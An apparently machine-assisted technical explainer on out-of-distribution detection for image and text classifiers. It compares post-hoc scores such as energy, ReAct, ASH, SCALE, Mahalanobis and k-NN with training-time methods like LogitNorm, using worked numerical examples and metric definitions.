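# Post-hoc and training-time out-of-distribution detection: what each costs and what it guarantees

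## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It is mostly used with classifiers, models that sort images or texts into a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained only on cats, dogs and horses will label a teapot as one of the three. An out-of-distribution detector flags such inputs so that a person can check them or the system can fall back on more cautious behavior. *Post-hoc* methods add a detector to a classifier that has already been trained, while *training-time* methods change the training itself so that unfamiliar inputs are easier to distinguish.

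The classifier gives the teapot a label because its class probabilities must sum to one and it has no entry for "none of these". Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, write a classifier as *f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*h*(*x*). Here *h* is nearly the whole network, which turns the input *x* into *features*, the vector of activations just before the last layer. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, using a different set of weights from *w* each time. These sums are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the teapot produces logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse, the exponentials are about 7.4, 54.6 and 2.7, so the output is "dog" with a probability of 84%. Because the exponential grows so fast, dog's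 lead of two over cat in the logits becomes a lead of more than seven to one in the probabilities.

Real classifiers behave much like this. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. For letters in assorted typefaces, the average was 92%.

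### What counts as out-of-distribution

An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from the distribution the classifier was trained on and belongs to one of its classes. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from outside that distribution and, unless stated otherwise, belongs to none of the classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and supplied one. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of its probability and none of the ID probability. Their example is a photograph of a car when the ID dataset contains animals. For classifiers, the distinction depends mostly on labels. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, require only that the ID and OOD classes not overlap.

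A blurry photograph of a dog may look unlike anything in the training set, but "dog" is still the right answer. A change in how inputs look, but not in what they are, is called *covariate shift*, and Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID. In earlier work, however, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and used product reviews as OOD examples, although product reviews can also be positive or negative. Under the current definition that is covariate shift, so some older results measure something slightly different from newer ones.

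OOD inputs also vary in how similar they are to the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, includes automobiles and trucks, and the related dataset CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a pickup truck is *near-OOD* and a photograph of a house number is *far-OOD*. Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 by content. This was hard to do for ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted its OOD test sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult" on ImageNet, and detectors can be expected to do worse on its near-OOD sets.

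### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a *score* *S*(*x*) for each input and compares it with a threshold λ. The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax probability. From here on, a higher score means the input is more like the training data, so the detector accepts the input as ID if *S*(*x*) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. A *false alarm* is an ID input that the detector flags, and a *miss* is an OOD input that it accepts. Raising the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

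Papers differ on whether high or low scores mean OOD, so anyone reading them or borrowing their code should check the sign first. Krumpl and colleagues use the rule just given. Zhang and colleagues define the score as "OOD-ness" and flag inputs *above* the threshold. Gupta and colleagues use both conventions. Their general rule flags high scores, but they negate the scores of detectors that measure distance in feature space, so low scores mean OOD for those detectors.

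Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, gives the best possible score in theory. With the sign convention used here, that score is the input's probability density among ID data divided by its density among OOD data. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score misses fewer OOD inputs. The ideal score therefore depends on which OOD inputs turn up. If they are all wolves, a good detector for the pet classifier must give low scores to anything wolfish. If they are all teapots, a wolfish animal is probably a dog, and the detector should accept it. Since the builder rarely knows what will turn up, every practical score involves some guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and a test result holds for the OOD inputs in the test.

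That ratio does not depend on labels, so a good OOD detector is not necessarily good at catching the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with fourteen methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, on CIFAR-10 test images each labeled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods by OOD detection and by how well they picked out avoidable error, meaning error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

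### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Two numbers dominate the reporting of results, and both are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a detector for the cat, dog and horse classifier gives these invented scores to five ID and five OOD photographs:

| ID input | Score | OOD input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in daylight | 0.97 | Wolf | 0.81 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0.93 | Donkey | 0.60 |
| Horse in a field | 0.88 | Sheep | 0.52 |
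| Dog behind a fence | 0.74 | Teapot | 0.35 |
| Blurry dog | 0.52 | Brick wall | 0.20 |

The *AUROC* is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The wolf scores below three of the ID inputs and the donkey below four. The sheep scores below four and ties with the blurry dog, and a tie counts as half, which makes 4.5. The teapot and the brick wall each score below all five. The total is 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 5 + 5 = 21.5, and 21.5 out of 25 is 86%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the two error rates against each other, in effect, as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals this probability.)

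AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is confident about out-of-distribution inputs. The digit classifier was confident about random noise, but it usually gave real digits higher probabilities, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling the two apart.

*FPR95* uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. Lower is better. With only five ID inputs, accepting four would be 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, and the threshold drops to 0.52, the score of the blurry dog. The wolf, the donkey and the sheep all score at least that high, so the detector accepts three of the five OOD inputs. That gives an FPR95 of 60%, which looks far worse than an AUROC of 86%.

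The blurry dog accounts for most of the poor result. Without it, the threshold rises to 0.74, the detector accepts only the wolf among the OOD images, FPR95 falls to 20% and AUROC rises to 95%. Real test sets are much larger (the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 9,000 ID test images, of which the detector may reject 450), so one image will not change the result this much, but the threshold still depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested the highest softmax probability as a score for a CIFAR-10 classifier against crops from another image collection. The AUROC was 95.3%, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

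The "FPR" in FPR95 is the false positive rate, and papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID, as in the calculation above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call OOD inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging everything up to the wolf's 0.81. This also flags two of the five ID inputs, the dog behind the fence and the blurry dog, so the same detector on the same data has an FPR95 of 40% instead of 60%.

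This can make different measurements look comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9% for the highest softmax probability on CIFAR-10, averaged over several OOD sets. The 34.7% that Liang and colleagues report is close, but one number counts false alarms and the other counts misses. The field still has no settled convention. Of two papers from May 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts the OOD inputs that the detector accepts, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts the ID inputs that it flags. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as positive. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

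Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Krumpl and colleagues describe deployment as a stream in which some unknown share of the inputs is OOD, and that share matters a great deal to whoever has to handle the flags. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs with an FPR95 of 20% catches 8 of the 10 but also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in sixty is correct. Some papers therefore also report AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), which changes with the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test. It also changes with which of the two counts as positive, and both dependencies make it awkward to compare across papers.

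### Post-hoc and training-time methods

Post-hoc detection began in 2016 with Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 2018 several groups changed the training instead. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on images from a generator network, and Hendrycks and colleagues did the same with real outliers, a method they named outlier exposure.

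The two approaches differ in whether they change the classifier's weights. A post-hoc detector leaves the weights unchanged, so the classifier gives every input the same label as before, and the detector is used only to decide whether to trust each label. A training-time method changes the loss, data, architecture or training schedule, which produces a different classifier whose accuracy must be measured again.

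A model trained this way still needs a score. After outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues still flagged inputs by their highest softmax probability, which the training had made more informative. An engineer can therefore combine a training method with a post-hoc score, and the combination sometimes does better than either part would suggest. Zhang and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-1K with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of training images and was not designed for OOD detection. With the highest softmax probability as the score, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5%. With ASH, a post-hoc method that prunes and rescales the network's late activations, it raised AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%.

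Some methods are close to the boundary between post-hoc and training-time. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance computes the average feature vector of each class over the training data, along with the spread around those averages, and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest average. This requires a pass through the training set, which somewhat resembles training, but it doesn't change the weights. Gupta and colleagues class it as post-hoc, in a subgroup they call "calibration-time". Unlike with simpler post-hoc scores, someone who has downloaded a finished model without its training data cannot fit the averages. DICE ignores some of the last layer's weights when it computes the score. It is also post-hoc, because the trained weights are kept and the classifier can still use them to assign labels.

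A post-hoc method may still use OOD data. Liang and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged but tuned two of their detector's settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. Krumpl and colleagues use the term "post-hoc" more strictly, ruling out OOD samples during calibration, but for detectors with adjustable settings they also used a validation set that contained some OOD samples.

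Short fine-tuning is a training-time method because it changes the model's weights, and any predicted label might change with them. Like post-hoc methods, though, it starts from a finished model, and it is quick. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied outlier exposure to image classifiers that had already finished their normal training, for 10 more epochs (passes through the training data), and for 2 epochs with text. They had to choose the strength of the outlier term so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

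## Adding a detector to a trained classifier

The first step in building a post-hoc detector is choosing which of the network's layers to use. The logits are the easiest to use because the classifier already computes them, but the features they are computed from carry more detail. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this research, turns a photograph into 2,048 features and then into 1,000 logits, one for each ImageNet class. Few detectors use layers much earlier than these features. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found in *ReAct* that ID and OOD images produce similar activations in early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, and that the activations differ most just before the output.

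Next, the builder fits any statistics the detector needs, such as the average features of each class. The detector can then compute a score for each new input. Where a paper gives OOD inputs higher scores, the formulas below reverse the sign so that in-distribution inputs score higher.

### Scores computed from the logits

The highest softmax probability needs only the logits and has no settings to tune. It is overconfident on some unfamiliar inputs, and it works less well when the new classes are similar to the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics and used the other five as OOD data. The AUROC was 75%, compared with 95% when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes.

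Part of the problem is in the softmax formula, which depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose one photograph gives the cat, dog and horse classifier logits of (10, 2, 1) and another gives (4, −4, −5). In both cases the leading logit is ahead of the others by 8 and 9. The highest probability is therefore the same for both:

1 / (1 + *e*⁻⁸ + *e*⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9995

Yet the first photograph produced a much stronger response. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. For logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, it is

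*S*(*x*) = log(exp *z*₁ + exp *z*₂ + … + exp *z*ₖ)

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. For the first photograph it is about 22,037, so the score is about 10. For the second it is about 54.6, so the score is about 4. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the score is never far above that logit unless many others are nearly as large. In physics, energy is the negative of this score, and many papers use that convention, under which familiar inputs have *low* energy.

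In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned its predicted class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both the largest logit and the energy score tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal.

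The energy score also misses ambiguity between known classes, which the softmax probability shows. With logits of (10, 10, 1), cat and dog are equally likely, and the highest probability is only 50%. The energy score is 10.7, higher than for the confidently classified photograph above. A high score may be right for OOD detection, since the animal probably is a cat or a dog, but an engineer who also wants to catch likely mistakes needs the softmax probability as well.

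Like the softmax baseline, the energy score needs only the logits. It assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits. In practice, this is usually true of trained networks, but the standard training loss doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues argue that training produces this pattern because each step raises the logit of the correct class, and that the score therefore follows the probability density of the training data. However, the loss, like the softmax, depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit for some inputs and not others would change the energy scores but not the loss. Two classifiers can therefore give identical probabilities and still rank inputs differently by energy score.

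The regularity is imperfect because some unfamiliar inputs produce large logits, and the energy score misses them. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score missed fewer OOD images than softmax at the 95% threshold on all six test sets, but it had the lower AUROC on two of them, textures and house numbers.

### Reshaping the activations first

Sun and colleagues traced some of those large logits back to the features. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ID images gave nearly the same average activation in every feature. For OOD images the averages varied widely, and a few features responded very strongly. Their method, ReAct, caps every feature at a constant *c* before the last layer:

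*h*ⱼ → min(*h*ⱼ, *c*)

The last layer then computes logits from the capped features, and the detector computes the energy score from those logits. It can use the softmax probability instead, but energy worked better in the paper's tests.

The builder needs a sample of ID activations to set the cap. Sun and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which was 1.0 for their ResNet-50. They chose the percentile using images of pure random noise as a substitute for OOD data, so the method needs no real OOD data. With the cap at the 90th percentile, FPR95 fell from 58% to 31%, but at the 65th percentile the cap also clipped the normal activations of ID images, and FPR95 rose to 75%.

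Sun and colleagues suggest that the abnormal activations come partly from batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages and variances recorded during training. Those values are wrong for OOD images. When the researchers recomputed them on a batch of OOD images, the activations looked normal and detection was better than with ReAct. A real detector cannot do this, because it would need a batch of inputs already known to be OOD. Batch normalization is not the only cause, since networks with two other kinds of normalization showed a similar pattern and also benefited from ReAct.

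ASH, by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removes small activations instead of capping large ones. For each input it finds the *p*-th percentile of that input's own activations and sets everything below it to zero. One version, ASH-P, stops there. ASH-B gives all the survivors the same value, chosen so that the total stays what it was before pruning. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(*r*), where

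*r* = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations)

ASH needs no statistics from the training data. Djurisic and colleagues tried a single threshold computed from the training set, but it worked less well than a separate one for each input. The builder still has to choose *p*, and the best values ranged from 65 to 95 depending on the dataset and the version of ASH.

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) concluded that ASH works because of its scaling and that its pruning does harm. The paper's method, SCALE, computes the same *r* as ASH but multiplies all the activations by exp(*r*).

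An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose a network has only four features, and a dog and a teapot both produce activations that add up to 10. The dog's activations are spread out, and the largest is 4. The teapot's are concentrated in one feature, which has an activation of 8. If *p* is 75, only the largest activation survives pruning. Then *r*, the total activation divided by the activation that survives, is 10/4 = 2.5 for the dog and 10/8 = 1.25 for the teapot, so exp(*r*) is about 12.2 for the dog and about 3.5 for the teapot.

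| Treatment | Dog | Total | Teapot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 8, 1, 1, 0 | 10 |
| ReAct | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 5 |
| ASH-P (pruning only) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| ASH-S (pruning and scaling) | 48.7, 0, 0, 0 | 48.7 | 27.9, 0, 0, 0 | 27.9 |
| SCALE (scaling only) | 48.7, 36.5, 24.4, 12.2 | 121.8 | 27.9, 3.5, 3.5, 0 | 34.9 |

The totals roughly indicate the size of the logits, and so the energy score. ReAct and scaling both favor the dog. Pruning alone favors the teapot, because the features it removes held more of the dog's activation than of the teapot's.

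Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this under two assumptions. The first is that the activations of ID and OOD inputs both follow rectified Gaussian distributions, which are normal distributions with every negative value replaced by zero. The second is that the mean divided by the standard deviation is higher for ID inputs. Then, over some range of *p*, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. This makes *r* larger for ID inputs, so scaling increases their activations more, and pruning removes more from their total.

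The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is weaker than Xu and colleagues concluded. They ran a chi-square test on each dataset and took average *p*-values above 0.05 as confirmation. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, with the lowest on OOD datasets. If the activations were Gaussian, the *p*-values would average about 0.5, so these results hint at a departure from the assumption. Sun and colleagues also used a rectified Gaussian for ID activations in their analysis of ReAct, but for OOD activations they used a distribution skewed toward high values because they had observed that skew.

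The two papers also disagree about the effect of pruning alone. Xu and colleagues found that, without scaling, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone raised ImageNet AUROC from 86.2% for plain energy to 89.0%. The papers' main ImageNet tests used different collections of OOD images, which may explain some of the conflict. Djurisic and colleagues also tried replacing the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, and AUROC still reached 90.8%. With random values, the only information left about the image is which features survived, which an explanation based on activation sizes doesn't account for. Both papers agree that scaling adds a great deal on top of pruning, but the evidence that pruning alone is harmful is mixed.

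A more recent variant, *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026), sets the percentile separately for each input. It slightly alters a small share of the image's pixels, chosen because they have little influence on the prediction, and measures how far the strongest activations move. They tend to move more for OOD images. The detector combines this movement with the size of the altered activations and ranks the result against a few ID images (ten were enough). It then gives stable inputs a larger scaling factor than unstable ones. This adds a second source of evidence, but the detector must run the network again on the altered image.

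ASH and SCALE use the ratio *r* to measure how concentrated the activations are. This works when activations are zero or positive, as they are after the rectifier (ReLU) at the end of a typical convolutional network. In many transformers the final features can be negative, so positive and negative values partly cancel in the sum and *r* no longer measures concentration. This is probably one reason why *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports an AUROC of 52% for ASH on a vision transformer, barely above chance.

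### Whether reshaping can change the predicted class

Softmax and energy scores are computed from the logits without changing them, so the predicted class stays the same. ReAct and ASH compute new logits, which may change the predicted class. ReAct caps features, which lowers the logits of classes that depend on them, and ASH prunes some features entirely. When Sun et al. (ReAct) and Djurisic et al. (ASH) used the reshaped features for classification, ImageNet accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point in each case.

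Xu and colleagues state that SCALE cannot change the label, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number keeps the logits in the same order. That would be true if the last layer only multiplied features by weights. It usually also adds a constant to each logit, called the *bias*, and their own formula applies the scaling before adding it:

*z*′ = exp(*r*) · *Wa* + *b*

Here *W* is the matrix of weights, *a* the features and *b* the biases. Suppose the weighted sums are 2.0 for cat and 1.9 for dog, with biases of 0 and 0.5. The original logits are 2.0 and 2.4, so the classifier predicts dog. If exp(*r*) is 12.2, the new logits are 24.4 for cat and 23.7 for dog, and the prediction changes to cat.

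The label can change only when another class had a larger weighted sum and the biases decided the original prediction. Such cases seem to be rare or to cancel out, because Xu and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy, to two decimal places, with and without SCALE. Still, the claim that scaling cannot change the label holds only if the last layer has no biases or equal ones. LTS, a related method that Regmi describes, scales the finished logits, including the biases, so it preserves their order.

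Reshaping the features need not affect the classifier's predictions. Sun and colleagues point out that once the detector accepts an input, the system can take the label from the original features. Only the last layer has to run twice, on the original features for the label and on the reshaped ones for the score. The accuracy losses for ReAct and ASH therefore apply only to systems that use a single reshaped pass for both.

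### Distances in feature space

Another group of detectors skips the last layer and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. A separate 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. Its fitted statistics are the mean feature vector *μ*ₖ of each class *k* and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread around those means. The score for an input with features *h* is

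*D*ₖ(*x*) = (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

*S*(*x*) = −minₖ *D*ₖ(*x*)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance in a direction where the features have a variance of 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 where the variance is 0.25. An input can therefore count as far away because of a small deviation in a direction in which the training images hardly vary.

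The method needs the training features and their labels, but no outliers. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that every class has the same covariance. The second assumption is partly practical, because ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix for each one.

Mahalanobis distance often detects far-OOD inputs well but near-OOD inputs poorly. To find out why, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD. They split the distance into contributions from each independent direction in feature space. OOD images were clearly farther away than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variation, but about equally far in the rest. There were so many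 of these remaining directions that their combined contribution obscured this difference, and the full distance had an AUROC of 75%.

Their fix, *relative* Mahalanobis distance, fits one more normal distribution to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. Writing *D*₀ for the distance to that distribution, the new score is

*S*(*x*) = −minₖ [*D*ₖ(*x*) − *D*₀(*x*)]

In a direction that does not separate the classes, each class's distribution is similar to the pooled one, so the two distances nearly cancel. The AUROC rose to 81%. In a simulation where only one direction distinguished OOD from ID inputs, it rose from 83% to 100%.

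Apart from constants, the new score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density of the closest class and that of the training data as a whole. This resembles the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, except that the pooled training data stands in for the unknown OOD inputs. But subtracting the pooled term removes differences in directions that do not separate the classes, so if an OOD input is unusual *only* in those directions, the relative distance will hardly change, however extreme the input is.

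The correction helps most when a network has not yet learned to focus on the differences between classes. Ren and colleagues tested both distances on CLINC, a set of requests to a digital assistant, using features from the language model BERT. Before BERT was trained on the task, plain distance had an AUROC of 75% and relative distance 92%. After it was trained on the ID requests, both reached about 98%. On a genomics task, however, the AUROC of plain distance fell from 66% early in training to 53% at the end, even though the classifier's test accuracy improved. The detector should therefore be tested again if the model is trained further.

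Another approach is to adjust the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that plain Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on near-OOD images, and its adjustment improved both plain and relative Mahalanobis distance.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced a different fault to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional normal distribution, their lengths would all be close to one value. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. The Mahalanobis score mostly followed the length, so inputs with shorter feature vectors tended to get higher scores, whether they were ID or OOD. When Müller and Hein shortened the feature vectors of OOD images, the detector missed more of them. This explains why the detector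 accepts plain black or single-color images, a failure earlier researchers had noticed. Such images barely activate the network, so their feature vectors are short.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

*h* → *h* / ‖*h*‖

Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes differ from the shared covariance. Normalizing the feature vectors roughly halved this mismatch in SwinV2-B, from 0.26 to 0.12, but left it at 0.05 in a vision transformer where the plain distance already worked well. Normalizing improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. It needs no extra data, and a builder can check in advance whether it is likely to matter by plotting the lengths of the training set's feature vectors.

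Nearest-neighbor detection, or *k*-NN, avoids the assumption of normal distributions. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score uses the distance from an input's features to its *k*-th nearest neighbor, here among the stored features of the training set:

*S*(*x*) = −‖*h* − *h*₍ₖ₎‖

In this formula, *h*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training vector. The standard version first scales all vectors to length one, so only their direction matters. Using the *k*-th neighbor instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to a single strange or mislabeled training image. The method needs no class labels and can handle a class whose features form several clusters or a curved shape, where a single mean would fall in a region with no training vectors.

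A *k*-NN detector has to keep the training features and search them for every input. For ImageNet that is about 1.28 million vectors, according to Gursoy and Mansard. The builder must also choose *k*. The method still assumes that the network places unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. Training a classifier to tell dogs from cats and horses doesn't require it to keep features that separate dogs from wolves. If the network places a wolf among the dogs, the wolf's neighbors are close and its score is high, so a better distance measure on the same features will not help.

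### Curvature and combined signals

Two detectors from 2026 use how sharply the classifier's output responds to small changes. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) introduced FOLD in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. FOLD uses *curvature*, the rate at which a slope changes. They first measured the curvature of the training loss as the network's weights vary. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature in any direction was about 200 on ID images, 1,200 on near-OOD images and 3,400 on far-OOD images.

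A modern network has too many weights for a detector to measure this on every input. FOLD instead uses the curvature of the energy function as the *features* vary, which has a simple formula because the last layer is linear. If *p*ₖ is the softmax probability of class *k* and *w*ₖ is that class's weight vector in the last layer, the total curvature works out to

*C*(*x*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ‖*w*ₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ *p*ₖ*w*ₖ‖²

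and, with the sign convention used here, the score is −*C*(*x*). This is the variance of the weight vectors, with each class counted according to its probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability. When two classes share the probability equally, it is a quarter of the squared distance between their weight vectors. Hesitating between two very different classes therefore counts as more suspicious than hesitating between two similar ones, a distinction that the highest softmax probability does not make.

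In this form the score depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so it has the same blind spot as the softmax baseline. It would give the same value for logits of (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5). Long feature vectors cause particular trouble, because they push the top probability toward 100% and the curvature toward zero. Park and colleagues therefore shorten the features first and compute the probabilities from the result:

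*h* → *h* / ‖*h*‖^α, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 1, all feature vectors have the same length, as in Müller and Hein's method. That setting worked well on CIFAR-10, but on a 200-class version of ImageNet it left FOLD and the energy score almost unable to separate ID from OOD inputs, and α had to be about 0.2. Full normalization can therefore help a Mahalanobis detector but severely weaken an energy-based one, because feature length distorts the Mahalanobis distance but contains much of the information the energy score uses.

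FOLD needs the features, the last layer's weights and a value for α. To choose α without outliers, Park and colleagues create imitation OOD examples from labeled ID images by deleting the logit of the correct class. For a photograph of a dog, they delete the "dog" logit and keep those for other classes, such as cat and horse. They then pick the α that best separates the altered examples from the originals. Real OOD images may not behave like the altered examples, and this method did not always pick a good α. On CIFAR-100, its choice gave an AUROC of 79.8%, compared with 81.9% for a fixed α.

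TriScore, by Gursoy and Mansard, combines three signals, on the reasoning that an input that fools one may not fool the others. The first is an energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes tend to have higher logits regardless of the input. The second, the *boundary probe*, estimates how small a change in the features would close the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four. It compares the size of that gap with how quickly it shrinks as the features change. The third is the disagreement between the classifier's probabilities for the original image and for two altered copies, one flipped horizontally and one slightly cropped.

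TriScore expresses each signal in standard deviations from its ID average, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and takes a weighted average. The score, in the convention used here, is the negative of that average. Each signal has a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of ID values for energy and the 70th for the other two. For each input, a signal that exceeds its threshold by *r* standard deviations gets a weight proportional to exp(*r*/0.6), and a signal below its threshold counts as *r* = 0. If only the disagreement signal is over its threshold, by 1.2 standard deviations, it gets 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each.

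The method computes its statistics from at most 5,000 ID images and needs neither outliers nor stored training features. However, it needs access to the network's gradients and runs the network three times per input. It also assumes that flipping and cropping leave the correct label unchanged, which is reasonable for animals but wrong for digits or printed text.

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore for images altered to fool the classifier. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the fifteen detectors they compared it with had a higher average AUROC. On unaltered images, the boundary probe largely duplicates softmax confidence, and its score is also high for difficult ID images, which can cause false alarms. On altered images with ResNet-50, the boundary probe alone did better than all three signals combined because the energy signal was weak. They recommend checking each signal separately on each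 network before using all three.

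## Retraining without example outliers

A post-hoc detector relies on the features and logits the classifier already produces. If training has made the classifier nearly 100% confident on almost every input, or has produced similar features for dogs and for wolves, which were not in the training data, the detector has little basis for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Changing how the classifier is trained can help with both problems, even without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

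### Fixing the length of the logits

Part of the overconfidence comes from *cross-entropy*, the standard training loss for classifiers. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the true class is *t* and the logits are *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the loss is

*L* = −log [exp *z*ₜ / (exp *z*₁ + … + exp *z*ₖ)]

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse. The probability of dog is then 84%, and the loss is 0.17. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the probability to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.02. Doubling them again cuts the loss to 0.0003. Once the classifier gets an example right, training can always reduce the loss further by making the logits larger, without improving accuracy.

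Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, tracked the length of the logit vector, ‖*z*‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. It kept growing during training, for OOD images as well as ID ones. Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by this length inside the loss:

*L* = −log [exp(*z*ₜ / τ‖*z*‖) / (exp(*z*₁ / τ‖*z*‖) + … + exp(*z*ₖ / τ‖*z*‖))]

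The logit vectors (2, 4, 1) and (8, 16, 4) both become (0.44, 0.87, 0.22) when divided by their lengths, so they have the same loss, and making the logits larger no longer reduces it. The network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the vector, which means raising the true class's logit relative to the others.

The constant τ, called the temperature, limits how confident the normalized predictions can be. With τ = 1 and three classes, the true class can receive a probability of at most 63%. Wei and colleagues prove that with τ = 1 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80. Such a high minimum makes the network hard to train. For CIFAR-10 they used τ = 0.04, which lowers the minimum almost to zero. They tuned τ on random noise, so the method needs no real OOD images.

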